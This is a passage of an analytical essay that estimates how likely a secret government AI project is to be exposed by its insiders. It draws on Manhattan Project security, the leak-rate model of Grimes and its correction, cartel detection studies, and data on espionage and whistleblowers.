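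The shortage of physicists also made it hard to exclude possible security risks. Groves hired Oppenheimer despite his past links with Communists. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party, but Groves ordered his clearance the next month because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Nobody has shown that Oppenheimer was a spy, but a project that cannot replace its experts has to trust some of them without being sure they are loyal.

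The people in charge of the Manhattan Project did not know how badly they had failed to keep it secret. The official history claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies, but FAS points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong. A government that believes its AI project is still secret may also be wrong.

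### Germany, the public and the Soviet Union

Project leaders expected a vigorous German spying effort but found no evidence of one during the war. If German or Japanese agents saw the *Cleveland Press* article, they do not seem to have done much with it. Wellerstein credits this partly to luck, since so many clues were available to anyone who looked.

The American public learned about the bomb on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced that one had destroyed much of Hiroshima. By then the Army had been running the project for just over three years. The Soviet Union was receiving information from Berkeley within about a year of the Army's takeover. Its first atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium design.

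The same workforce, under the same rules, therefore kept the secret from Germany and Japan, and from most of the public until the government chose to reveal it, but not from the Soviet Union. One reason is that the Soviet Union had sympathisers among the scientists and, as a wartime ally, a large diplomatic staff in the United States who could meet them. Germany had far fewer sympathisers and contacts, and many of the project's leading physicists had fled from it or its allies. An analyst estimating how likely an AI researcher is to talk should also consider which countries or causes that researcher might want to help.

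### What compartments cost

The scientists disliked compartmentalisation more than any other part of the security system. They were used to sharing results freely and now needed permission. In June 1943, Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, agreed which information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. The agreement named the people who could take part in these exchanges and excluded most details about weapons, production reactors and schedules. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago in person.

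Such rules slow research because someone who needs an answer may not know that a colleague already has it. They may spend weeks solving the same problem again, or abandon an idea that the answer would have saved. Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists, later told Congress that compartments had delayed the realisation that enough uranium-235 for a bomb could be produced. He claimed that the United States could have had it 18 months earlier without them. He also thought that important matters "gradually leak through anyway". Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month because he found the policy so depressing.

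Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" and believed it made the work more efficient by keeping people on their own tasks. British officials who arrived in late 1942 thought the project already had too many compartments to work efficiently. They also found that the Americans used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

Szilard's figure of 18 months and Groves's claim of greater efficiency are both hard to check, because nobody ran the project again under different rules. James Franck, a physicist who had worked on the project, took a position between them. In September 1945 he admitted that the Army had needed to be strict, but said that its secrecy had wasted talent and time. His view is more persuasive than either extreme because he was partly defending a policy that had frustrated his colleagues, but he did not estimate the loss.

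Some arrangements fell between strict compartments and open sharing. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces a memo in which Oppenheimer tried to find a middle way between Groves's rules and the free exchange most scientists wanted. Britain's wartime codebreakers worked in strict compartments at Bletchley Park, but their successor agency, GCHQ, relied more on vetting its staff and let them share more with each other. Sharing more helps people work together, but it also lets a spy who passes the vetting learn more.

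Delay is also a security problem, because the people who know a project's purpose have longer to reveal it. Compartments would reduce the number of people who know the purpose of the large AI project described above, but if they added 18 months to the work, the project would have to stay hidden for 51 months instead of 33.

### Whether AI research divides as well

Parts of AI development are easy to separate. The A.X K2 team listed its data staff separately from its model staff. Someone who removes duplicate web pages does not need to know what the finished model will do. Engineers can write and maintain general training software for many models without seeing the results of any of them.

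Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model. He thinks the strictest security rules would apply only to small groups who work directly with those models.

An AI project may also have a better cover story than the Manhattan Project did. A factory that takes in trainloads of material and ships nothing out looks strange. A data centre takes in electricity and sends out data, and passers-by cannot tell whether it is training a secret model or storing photographs.

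Researchers are much harder to divide up. When a large training run goes wrong, the fault may lie in the data, the code or the chips, and the people looking for it may need to see all three. Teams often share a codebase, so one group can read another's changes, and a computing cluster, so everyone notices when thousands of chips become unavailable. They also share people, as the overlap between the two A.X teams shows, and people who change teams take what they know with them. A company could use separate code, chips and staff for a secret project, but the project would then lose some of the benefit of being inside an existing AI company.

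AI engineers are also better able than the Oak Ridge workers were to recognise what they see. Almost nobody in 1944 had seen a uranium plant before, so a false explanation was hard to challenge. An engineer who has worked on several training runs may recognise another from a graph of its progress or the pattern of traffic between chips.

Nevo's argument is about theft, which is a narrower question than whether a project can hide its purpose. Keeping engineers away from the weights makes the model harder to steal, but they may still know that it exists and roughly how capable it is. Compartments are therefore likely to hide the project's method better than its existence. They may also hide a particular use of the model, such as planning cyberattacks, from researchers who know they are training a frontier system.

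Physical isolation could make up for some of this, but it might drive people away. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota. According to the same article, background checks might be impossible to complete for many of the people a government project would want, since by some measures nearly half of the top researchers are originally from China.

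The table below sorts the people in the three hypothetical AI projects by how much they know. The lower figure for knowing insiders assumes that compartments work well and only the leaders and half of the researchers know the purpose. Half is roughly the share of A.X K2's research staff who worked on the model rather than the data. The higher figure assumes that all the researchers and the people who run the computing cluster work it out. Any of them who don't know the purpose are in the second group, people who see a telling part, along with suppliers and finance staff. Builders, site staff and data contractors are in the last group, though a technician who can read the power meters might belong in the second.

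| What they know | Lean | Middle | Large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowing insiders | 60 to 130 | 180 to 380 | 700 to 1,500 |
| People who see a telling part | 40 to 110 | 250 to 450 | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| People who see nothing unusual | 200 | 2,650 | 13,500 |
| **Total** | **370** | **3,280** | **16,200** |

Knowing insiders make up 4% to 9% of the large project and 16% to 35% of the lean one. Both shares are far above *Life*'s 0.2% for the Manhattan Project, and above the 1% that a more generous count would give. The bomb needed enormous factories whose workers did not have to understand what they were making. An AI project has fewer such jobs, and almost no builders if it takes over an existing data centre. But the large AI project would have about as many knowing insiders as *Life*'s figure of a thousand for the Manhattan Project, and the lean one about a tenth as many.

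## Turning a headcount into a probability of exposure

The third step of the estimate is to choose the leak rate, *p*, which is one insider's yearly chance of causing exposure. Finding a believable value of *p* is much harder than turning it into a probability for the whole project, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### The simplest formula

The chance that one insider gets through a year without exposing the project is 1 − *p*. If a second insider acts independently, the chance that both do so is (1 − *p*)². For *N* insiders over *t* years, it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* × *t* times. The chance of exposure is whatever remains:

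chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost equal to e^(−*p*), where e is about 2.718. This gives a simpler version, in which exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*:

chance of exposure ≈ 1 − exp(−*Npt*)

*Npt* is the expected number of exposures if the same project could be exposed more than once. While *Npt* is well below 1, the chance of exposure is roughly equal to it, so doubling the number of insiders about doubles the risk. Above 1, the chance levels off. It is 63% when *Npt* is 1 and 95% when *Npt* is 3.

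The formula assumes that insiders leak independently of each other, whether deliberately or by accident, that everyone has the same leak rate, which stays constant over time, and that one leak is enough to end the secret. The definition of *p* partly satisfies the third assumption because it counts only leaks that cause exposure. It therefore excludes the Manhattan Project's many recorded leaks, which did not expose the bomb to the public.

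The value of *p* also depends on the audience, so an analyst should run the formula separately for a rival state and for the public.

Suppose a project has 10,000 insiders, including 1,000 knowing insiders, and has to stay secret for two years. Over that time, all the insiders together account for 20,000 person-years, and the knowing insiders account for 2,000 of those.

### An estimate from three scandals

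The best-known attempt to measure *p* comes from a paper about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long people could have kept quiet if, for example, NASA had faked the Moon landings. He first calculated φ, the chance that at least one of *N* conspirators fails in a given year, and then used φ as the average number of failures per year. *L* is the chance of exposure by year *t*:

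φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*L* = 1 − exp(−φ*t*)

For small groups, φ is almost the same as *Np*, so the result agrees with the simpler formula. For very large groups, the chance of exposure is lower than under the simpler formula, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. This limit also means that *L* can't reach 95% in less than three years, however many people are involved. In the paper, a Moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would pass 95% after 3.68 years, compared with 1.8 years under the simpler formula at the same leak rate.

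Grimes estimated his leak rates from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that when each secret came out, it had had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by then, which gives a minimum *p* for a known headcount and duration.

In the first case, the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how extensively the US National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring internet users, including through its PRISM programme. In the second, the US Public Health Service was studying African-American men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld penicillin from them after doctors knew it could cure them. Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. In the third, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about unreliable forensic tests before the problem became public in 1998.

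| Secret | People counted | Years | Estimated *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (about 4 per million) |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ (about 4 per million) |
| FBI forensic errors | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (245 per million) |

The headcounts are rough and deliberately high. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. The 6,700 is a recent count of officers in the whole Public Health Service, because historical figures were hard to find. The 500 is the modern staff of the FBI's forensic laboratory. A higher headcount lowers the estimated chance that any one person exposes the secret, so Grimes regarded the resulting rates as favourable to conspirators.

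The FBI case shows how much these choices matter. Grimes counted from 1992, when Whitehurst's letters began. Counting from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would lower the rate to 21 per million. Keeping the 1992 date but including only the 28 analysts who specialised in comparing hairs would give a rate of about 4,400 per million. The highest estimate for this one scandal is therefore about 200 times the lowest.

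For his main results, Grimes used the lowest of his three rates and calculated how many people could keep a secret with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. The limit is 2,521 people for five years, 1,257 for ten and 125 for a century. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit would be 42.

The paper concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but this does not follow from the low rate of four leaks per million person-years. At that rate, a group of 1,000 would have an even chance of keeping its secret for about 170 years. Its chance of exposure would pass 5% after about 12 years, which matters for a faked Moon landing that must stay secret forever, but not for a project that needs only two or three years.

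In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied an expanded version of the model to claims that the pandemic was a hoax or a deliberate plot, and again concluded that such conspiracies would soon be exposed.

### The same project at two leak rates

The 10,000 insiders in the example have about an 8% chance of exposing the project within two years at the low rate and a 99% chance at the high rate. For the 1,000 knowing insiders alone, the chances are 0.8% and 39%. The formula matters less than the rate, since Grimes's formula would lower the 99% to 84% and the 39% to 35%.

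*N* and *p* appear in the formula only as a product, so a tenfold error in the leak rate changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the headcount. The high leak rate is 60 times the low one, a bigger gap than the one between the headcounts of the lean and large AI projects described earlier. Effort is therefore better spent on refining the leak rate than the headcount, especially if the rate comes from a single scandal.

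The 0.8% is also misleading because it comes from applying a rate for all staff to a group made up only of knowing insiders. Grimes got the low rate by dividing by everyone at the NSA. If only a tenth of them knew about the surveillance, the rate per knowing insider would be ten times higher. Using that rate for the 1,000 knowing insiders in the example brings the chance back to 8%. An analyst can count everyone or only those who know, but has to count the same way in the historical case and the new one.

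### The mathematical error

Grimes also considered groups that shrink over time. A conspiracy that only has to hide a single past event needs no new members, and the original ones eventually die. For this case he put the number of conspirators remaining at time *t* directly into his formula. For a group that started with 5,000 people and halved every ten years, with a leak rate of five per million, the calculated chance that the secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell.

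That is impossible, because a secret that has come out by year 14 has also come out by year 30. Jonathan Jones compared the falling curves to dead patients coming back to life in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment he posted on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016) three days after publication. The formula treated the group as if it had always been as small as it was at the end, ignoring the earlier years when more people could have talked.

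Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula about a month later. The new version adds up the risk from each moment:

*L* = 1 − exp(−∫φ(*s*) d*s*), with the integral running from 0 to *t*

With this formula, the chance of exposure can only rise. In the shrinking-group example, it is about 20% after 14 years instead of 12%, and eventually approaches 30%.

The correction also changed the paper's estimate of how many people could hide a single event. In the original, about 650 people, aged 40 on average, could do so with no more than a 5% chance of ever being found out. The corrected figure is 1,328 people, but it covers only the first ten years. Without that time limit, the new formula gives about 380.

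Other readers thought the problems went further. In the discussion that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins argued that without its faulty sections the paper was just a standard probability curve, with a leak rate taken from three cases whose rates differed by a factor of more than 50. The economist Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had already published methods for handling changing risks in 1972. He thought the paper's only new contribution was its data, and that three cases were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that nobody seemed to have applied this mathematics to conspiracies before, that three estimates were better than none, and that the main results assumed a constant number of people.

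Bauch was right about the main results, which the correction left unchanged. Robbins and Tol were right that the results are only as accurate as the leak rate they use. People outside the field have still relied on the paper with great confidence. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) mentions hearing it cited on *Thought for the Day*, a religious slot on BBC radio, as evidence for the resurrection of Christ.

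The corrected formula is useful for an AI project because its headcount usually grows. If the 1,000 knowing insiders in the example are there from the start and the other 9,000 join at an even pace over the two years, those 9,000 contribute 9,000 person-years instead of 18,000. The total falls from 20,000 to 11,000, which lowers the chance of exposure at the low rate from 8% to about 4%.

### What one exposed secret can tell an analyst

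Even if the NSA headcount were exactly right, the evidence would be one exposure in 180,000 person-years, or 5.6 per million. But a single event depends heavily on chance. Snowden might have taken a different job, or someone else might have talked three years earlier.

A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the leak rate is. For one observed event, the standard interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected events. Dividing by 180,000 gives a leak rate between 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.14 to 31 per million. If the true rate were above this range, the chance of seeing one exposure or none would be less than 2.5%, and if it were below, the chance of seeing any would be less than 2.5%. The table applies both ends of the interval to the example, alongside the two rates used above.

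| Leak rate per million person-years | All 10,000 insiders | 1,000 knowing insiders |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.14 (lower end of the NSA interval) | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 4.1 (low rate) | 8% | 0.8% |
| 31 (upper end of the NSA interval) | 46% | 6% |
| 245 (high rate) | 99% | 39% |

The same calculation for the FBI case gives 8 to 1,900 per million. A rate of 20 per million is inside both intervals, so chance alone might explain the 60-fold gap between the two estimates. The gap might also reflect a real difference between the organisations or errors in the headcounts, and one event from each organisation isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

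These intervals account only for chance. A more serious problem is that the sample is skewed, because all three secrets came out and, as The Correspondent notes, nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed hidden.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 100 secret projects each have 1,000 insiders and a true leak rate of ten per million, and that each project ends after ten years. Insiders would expose nine or ten of the projects, after about five years on average. An analyst who knew only about those projects and used Grimes's method would estimate a leak rate of about 150 per million, which is 15 times too high. The average is about five years mostly because the projects lasted ten. If the true rate were one per million, insiders would expose only about one project, but probably also about halfway through.

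Grimes acknowledged that using exposed secrets might make *p* too high. He thought his inflated headcounts, which lower *p*, more than made up for this, and pointed out that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate is also an exposed secret, so it has the same problem. Nobody knows the size of either error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Secrets that never came out are hard to study. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats from people and AI systems, argues that organisations tend to underestimate covert activity because they treat a lack of evidence as proof that nothing is happening. A leak rate based on press reports may therefore overestimate the risk of public exposure, because it omits secrets that were kept, and underestimate the risk of exposure to a rival state, because it omits spies who were never caught.

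### Evidence from price-fixing cartels

Economists face the same problem when they study cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. They have more data than Grimes had, because competition authorities have caught hundreds of cartels. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimates from the lifetimes of known US cartels that the authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a given cartel each year. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applies the same method to the European Union and gets about 13%. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) gets 10.7%.

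García-Verdugo and colleagues also describe a method that the economist Peter Ormosi borrowed from ecology. Biologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many reappear in a later sample. Ormosi did the same with companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels more than once, and estimated a yearly chance of detection that mostly varied between 10% and 20%. This method also depends on companies already caught, so its result is again an upper limit.

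The estimates are upper limits because cartels can end without anyone catching them. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) models this with two yearly probabilities: λ, the chance that a cartel collapses by itself, and ρ, the chance that the authorities discover it while it is active. The average cartel then lasts 1 / (λ + ρ − λρ) years. An average of just under six years could mean a 17% chance of discovery and no chance of collapse, in which case the authorities eventually catch every cartel. The same average could also mean a 16% chance of collapse and a 1% chance of discovery, in which case they catch about one in 17.

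Harrington and Wei also asked whether discovered cartels last longer or shorter than cartels in general. If all cartels have the same λ and ρ, the average lifetimes are equal. If some collapse more easily than others, the fragile ones tend to disappear before anyone catches them, so the discovered cartels are unusually long-lived. If some are easier to discover, the discovered cartels include more of these, which tend to be short-lived. The two effects nearly cancelled for 224 US cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985. The discovered cartels lasted 5.8 years on average, which could be up to 10% more or 15% less than the figure for all cartels. The combined chance of collapse or discovery was about 17% a year.

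A secret AI project can also end without exposure, for example because it runs out of money or the government announces it. Even a long list of exposed projects with exact dates would therefore give only the rate at which projects end, and *p* could be much lower. To separate *p* from that rate, an analyst would need records of projects that finished in secret and became public years later through declassified files.

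The cartel figures can't replace *p* directly, because they describe whole cartels. If 20 people knew about a typical cartel (an assumption), a 15% yearly chance of detection would mean a yearly rate of about 8,000 per million for each person, or 33 times the high rate in the example. But the authorities can find a cartel without any insider talking, for instance after customers complain about suspicious prices. Many competition authorities also reduce or cancel the fine of a company that reports its own cartel, and staff on a secret AI project may have no similar reason to confess.

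### More realistic assumptions

The analyst can also use a separate leak rate for each group of insiders instead of a single rate for everyone. The analyst multiplies each group's headcount by its leak rate and its time on the project, adds the results, and uses the sum in place of *Npt*. If the 1,000 knowing insiders in the example have the high rate and the other 9,000 have the low one, the sum is 0.49 + 0.07 = 0.56, and the chance of exposure is 43%.

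Most of that risk comes from a tenth of the people. Removing half of the 9,000 would lower the chance from 43% to 41%, while removing half of the 1,000 would lower it to 27%. Compartmentalizing the work or automating research could therefore reduce the risk a lot even if the total headcount hardly changed. These two rates only illustrate the method. The next section covers data on people with security clearances, which are a better basis for real rates.

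Leak rates can also change over time, particularly if people become alarmed by what they are doing. Grimes allowed for this in the Tuskegee case by counting from 1947, when penicillin had made it indefensible to leave the men untreated, instead of from 1932, when the study began. In an AI project, the equivalent moment might come when a test shows that the model can do something dangerous. If the 1,000 knowing insiders leak at the low rate for 18 months and at the high rate for the last six, their chance of exposing the project is 12%, and about 95% of that risk falls in the last six months. A year and a half of secrecy may therefore be very weak evidence that the project will stay secret until the end.

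Removing people can also raise the leak rate among those who remain. Grimes considered a conspiracy that frightens its members by getting rid of some of them, so that each remaining person's leak rate rises as fast as the group shrinks. The number of people multiplied by the rate then stays the same, so the risk of exposure doesn't fall. A project that dismissed half of its researchers after a dispute about safety might not reduce its risk either, especially since the people it dismissed would still know the secret.

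Independence is the hardest of the three assumptions to replace. Colleagues share a workplace, managers and often an opinion of the project, so they may all be loyal or all be unhappy. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that all 10,000 insiders have the low rate or that all have the high one. The chance of exposure is then the average of 8% and 99%, or about 54%. Averaging the two rates first and then applying the formula gives 92%. That would be correct if the insiders were a random mixture of loyal and unhappy people, because a group that large would almost certainly include someone who talked. When people's attitudes are linked, a very large project has a better chance of staying secret than the simple formula suggests.

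Links between people can also make exposure more likely. An engineer with doubts may keep quiet until a colleague admits to sharing them, and then the two may go to a reporter together. A second source makes the story easier to believe. If the public would ignore one source but believe two, the 1,000 knowing insiders at the high rate would have a 9% chance of exposing the project instead of 39%, assuming they acted independently. If the first person to speak out usually persuaded a second, the chance would be close to 39% again.

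## How often insiders talk, and why

Grimes took his leak rates only from secrets that insiders had exposed. A better method is to start with a large group of people who hold secrets and count how many have talked. The roughly four million Americans with security clearances are such a group, and the Department of Defense keeps a database of known American spies.

### Spies among people with clearances

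*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people from this database. Courts convicted most of them. The rest include people who defected or died before trial, if the evidence against them was clear. Investigators stopped 54 of the 209 before they passed anything on. When they began spying, 138 had a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

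Calculating a rate also requires the number of person-years, which is harder to find. Nobody produced a complete count of clearance holders until 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. GAO, the audit office of Congress, made several earlier estimates. Its *The Government's Program for Protecting National Security Information* (1985) gives 4.3 million for March 1985, excluding the CIA and NSA, and its *Information and Personnel Security* (1986) gives 3.6 million for the end of 1985. GAO's estimate for 1993 was 3.2 million. The official count peaked at 5.1 million in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

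The table assumes an average of 4 million clearance holders throughout.

| Began spying | Spies with a clearance | Person-years | Known spies per million person-years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 33 × 4 million = 132 million | 0.39 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 10 × 4 million = 40 million | 1.25 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 26 × 4 million = 104 million | 0.36 |
| **All years** | **138** | **276 million** | **0.50** |

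At the overall rate, one clearance holder in two million becomes a known spy each year. Changing the assumed average number of clearance holders makes little difference. An average of 3 million would raise the rate to 0.67 per million, and 5 million would lower it to 0.40. In October 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, but only 2.9 million had it (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020)). Counting only those with access would raise the overall rate to about 0.7 per million.

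People with more access were more likely to become known spies. Since 1990, 26 of the 37 cleared spies held a Top Secret clearance, although only a third of eligible people had one in 2019. If that share was typical, the rate for Top Secret holders was about 0.75 per million, nearly five times the rate for other eligible people. Top Secret holders are more attractive recruits for foreign intelligence services, and security officers have more reason to watch them.

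The 62 spies without a clearance include people whom a project's headcount would miss. Ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see, and two had kept documents after losing access. One of the two was Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer who resented the terms of his retirement from Lockheed in 1989 and took home papers on Navy stealth programmes. He later offered to sell them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000. Another 21 had an accomplice with access. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, transcribed the notes and documents that her husband brought home from the State Department, and the couple passed them to Cuba for decades. An AI project's former researchers and the partners of its current ones pose similar risks.

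### The spies nobody has caught

Herbig has no doubt that investigators have missed other spies. Some known spies escaped notice for many years. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, later a US government lawyer, in 1983, but the public did not learn of it until 2013. The FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer, in 2008, 23 years after he stopped giving documents to Israel.

Because of such delays, the figures for recent decades are probably too low. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the first period to 18% in the last, which Herbig calls heartening. But some people who began after 1990 may have spied for many years and still been uncaught in 2015, and both the 18% and the rate of 0.36 would omit them.

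Nobody knows what share of spies get caught. If one in ten does, the overall rate is 5 per million person-years instead of 0.5.

The number of spies also depends on how a spy is defined. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, identified 1,485 spies who targeted the US government or private organisations on American soil between 1990 and 2019. That is 22 times the 67 that Herbig counted for 1990 to 2015. Herbig included only US citizens, most of whom took national security information. Nowrasteh's broader definition may suit an AI company better, because the company's secrets are commercial and many of its researchers are foreign. However, there is no matching count of the employees who could have spied.

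### Careless talk

Careless talk is far more common than spying, and the Manhattan Project's 1,500 leak cases give a rough idea of how common. According to FAS, they date from September 1943 onwards, and security officers also took action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material. If the project's contractors, whose workforce peaked at 125,310, employed 100,000 people on average over the two years to August 1945, the workforce accumulated 200,000 person-years:

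1,500 / 200,000 = 0.0075, or 7,500 cases per million person-years

That is one case a year for every 133 workers. The true rate may be lower, because the officers may have kept counting cases until the end of 1946. But even if the workforce had stayed at its peak until then, the total would be about 417,000 person-years, and the rate would be 3,600 cases per million person-years.

These rates are 7,000 to 15,000 times the rate for known spies, mainly because they count different events. Security officers could open a leak case after a single unwise remark, while Herbig's database includes only people who did something much more serious and left clear evidence of it. The Manhattan Project also had about 100 suspected espionage cases, or 500 per million person-years if they are spread over the same 200,000 person-years. Careless talk was therefore 15 times as common as suspected spying in the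 same workforce. Suspected spying on this wartime weapons project was in turn 1,000 times as common as proven spying among all clearance holders, partly because some spies were never caught.

None of the 1,500 cases exposed the bomb to the public. When an event has not happened in *n* tries, its chance per try is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 0.2%. Careless talk would then cause public exposure at most 15 times per million person-years. Wartime censorship helped keep the rate that low, and a peacetime project could not count on such censorship.

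### Los Alamos as a high estimate

Unlike most clearance holders, the staff of Los Alamos knew secrets that a foreign government would take great risks to obtain. At least four people there spied for the Soviet Union: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer. The laboratory had perhaps 2,000 employees, and the town had up to 6,000 residents. Over the 28 months or so before Hiroshima, that is between 4,700 and 14,000 person-years, or roughly 300 to 900 spies per million person-years.

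The Los Alamos rate is 600 to 1,800 times the average for clearance holders. It is probably too high for secret laboratories in general, because Los Alamos is a famous failure from a time when the Soviet Union had unusually many sympathisers. But a frontier AI project would also have a few hundred experts whose knowledge a rival state badly wants, so the average clearance holder is a poor guide to how they will behave.

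### Why people spy

Money was the most common main motive for spying in every period Herbig studied, but it has become less dominant since the 1980s. It was the main motive for 44% of those who began before 1980, 63% of those who began in the 1980s and 37% of those who began later. Over the same periods, the share who acted mainly from divided loyalties went from 22% to 18% and then to 35%. Herbig counts people as having divided loyalties if they put another country or cause before the United States, so the category covers ideology as well as family ties abroad.

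She suggests that travel and the internet have made it easier to keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. Some of the change is because the database now includes more people who broke export laws or worked as unregistered foreign agents.

Grievance was the main motive for 15% of spies who began after 1989, but it often accompanied another motive. Another 10% spied mainly to please someone. Benjamin Bishop, a military contractor, gave classified information to a Chinese student with whom he was having an affair. Since 1990, friends or relatives have recruited about 40% of the spies who did not volunteer. AI researchers often know each other from universities and previous jobs, so a foreign intelligence service would have many such routes to them.

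People who sell secrets for money can have other motives too. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to the Soviet Union because he needed $50,000 to pay his debts, but he later explained that the money mattered less for what it could buy than for showing that he was "not a failure". Few other spies made much money, and 68% of those who began spying after 1989 received nothing. Many of the unpaid spies had never asked for money or were caught before they received any.

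### Why people blow the whistle

Herbig's categories do not include conscience, the main motive in studies of whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, covers 30 people chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, with intelligence the most common. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic articles. They recorded a motive only when they had good evidence for it, so their percentages are minimums.

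At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. At least 33% also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Because whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled, Beri and Baker compared their accounts with other people's and with the situation of colleagues who stayed silent. They also cite a 2010 study of people who had reported drug companies and stood to receive a share of any money the government recovered. These whistleblowers still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons.

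Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity. This figure is less reliable than the one for moral motives, because people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous and appear on a list. Even if the lists were representative, the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 31%.

The sample also contains no one who discovered wrongdoing and said nothing, so it shows why people speak up but not how often they do. If 1,000 employees see something alarming and one reports it for moral reasons, 100% of the whistleblowers have a moral motive, even though 999 other employees, who may have the same morals, kept quiet.

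The timing of the reports is more relevant to a secret project. At least 67% of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Half went outside the organisation first, and at least 83% eventually did. A researcher who learns something alarming six months into a two-year project would have plenty of time to expose it. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing, which suggests that most of the risk comes from insiders who understand what the project is doing.

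### Snowden

Edward Snowden is the best-known recent case of one insider with wide access. He had worked as a systems administrator for the NSA and could copy files about programmes he had no part in. In 2013 he gave thousands of them to journalists in Hong Kong, saying the public should decide whether the surveillance was acceptable. He then flew to Russia, out of reach of American prosecutors. The documents made his story very hard to deny. In an AI project, the people who run the computing cluster might have similar access, even if they do no research.

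Herbig classes seven of the 67 most recent cases as leaks, and discusses Snowden as an eighth although he has not stood trial. Eight leakers in 104 million person-years is a rate of 0.08 per million person-years. Grimes's figure for the NSA is about 50 times higher because he divided by the staff of the one agency where the leak occurred. But 0.08 is too low, because it counts only people whom the government identified and, apart from Snowden, prosecuted. Such prosecutions were rare before 2009, and many officials who talk to reporters are never prosecuted.

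After Snowden's leak, the government reduced the number of people who could leak by cutting the number with security clearances. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the number of clearance holders fell by 20% between 2013 and 2016. POGO also attributes the cuts to a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard and a series of faulty background checks.

### What makes people less likely to talk

Vetting removes some risky people before they learn anything. In 2012 the CIA rejected 4.9% of the clearance applications it reviewed, and the NSA rejected 5.7%. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives rates from zero to 5.9% for ten intelligence agencies. The rates differ partly because some agencies turn people away before the clearance stage. It is unclear how many rejected applicants would have leaked, and the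 138 cleared spies had all passed vetting.

Vetting may still stop a planted applicant. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, an American graduate, $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and the CIA. He failed the State Department's entrance examination twice. The CIA invited him for final interviews in 2010, and the FBI then arrested him for lying on his application.

Checks also take time. At one agency in 2017, the slowest tenth of Top Secret cases took at least 440 days, which would use up most of an 18-month project. Repeated checks may help with people who change after joining. Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reports that everyone in a national security position now undergoes continuous automated checks, but these began too recently to affect Herbig's figures much.

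High pay has a more limited effect. It makes debt a less likely motive and gives people more to lose. But even if good salaries had stopped every spy who acted mainly for money, the rate since 1990 would have been only 37% lower. Pay would have even less effect on people who act from conscience or loyalty to another country.

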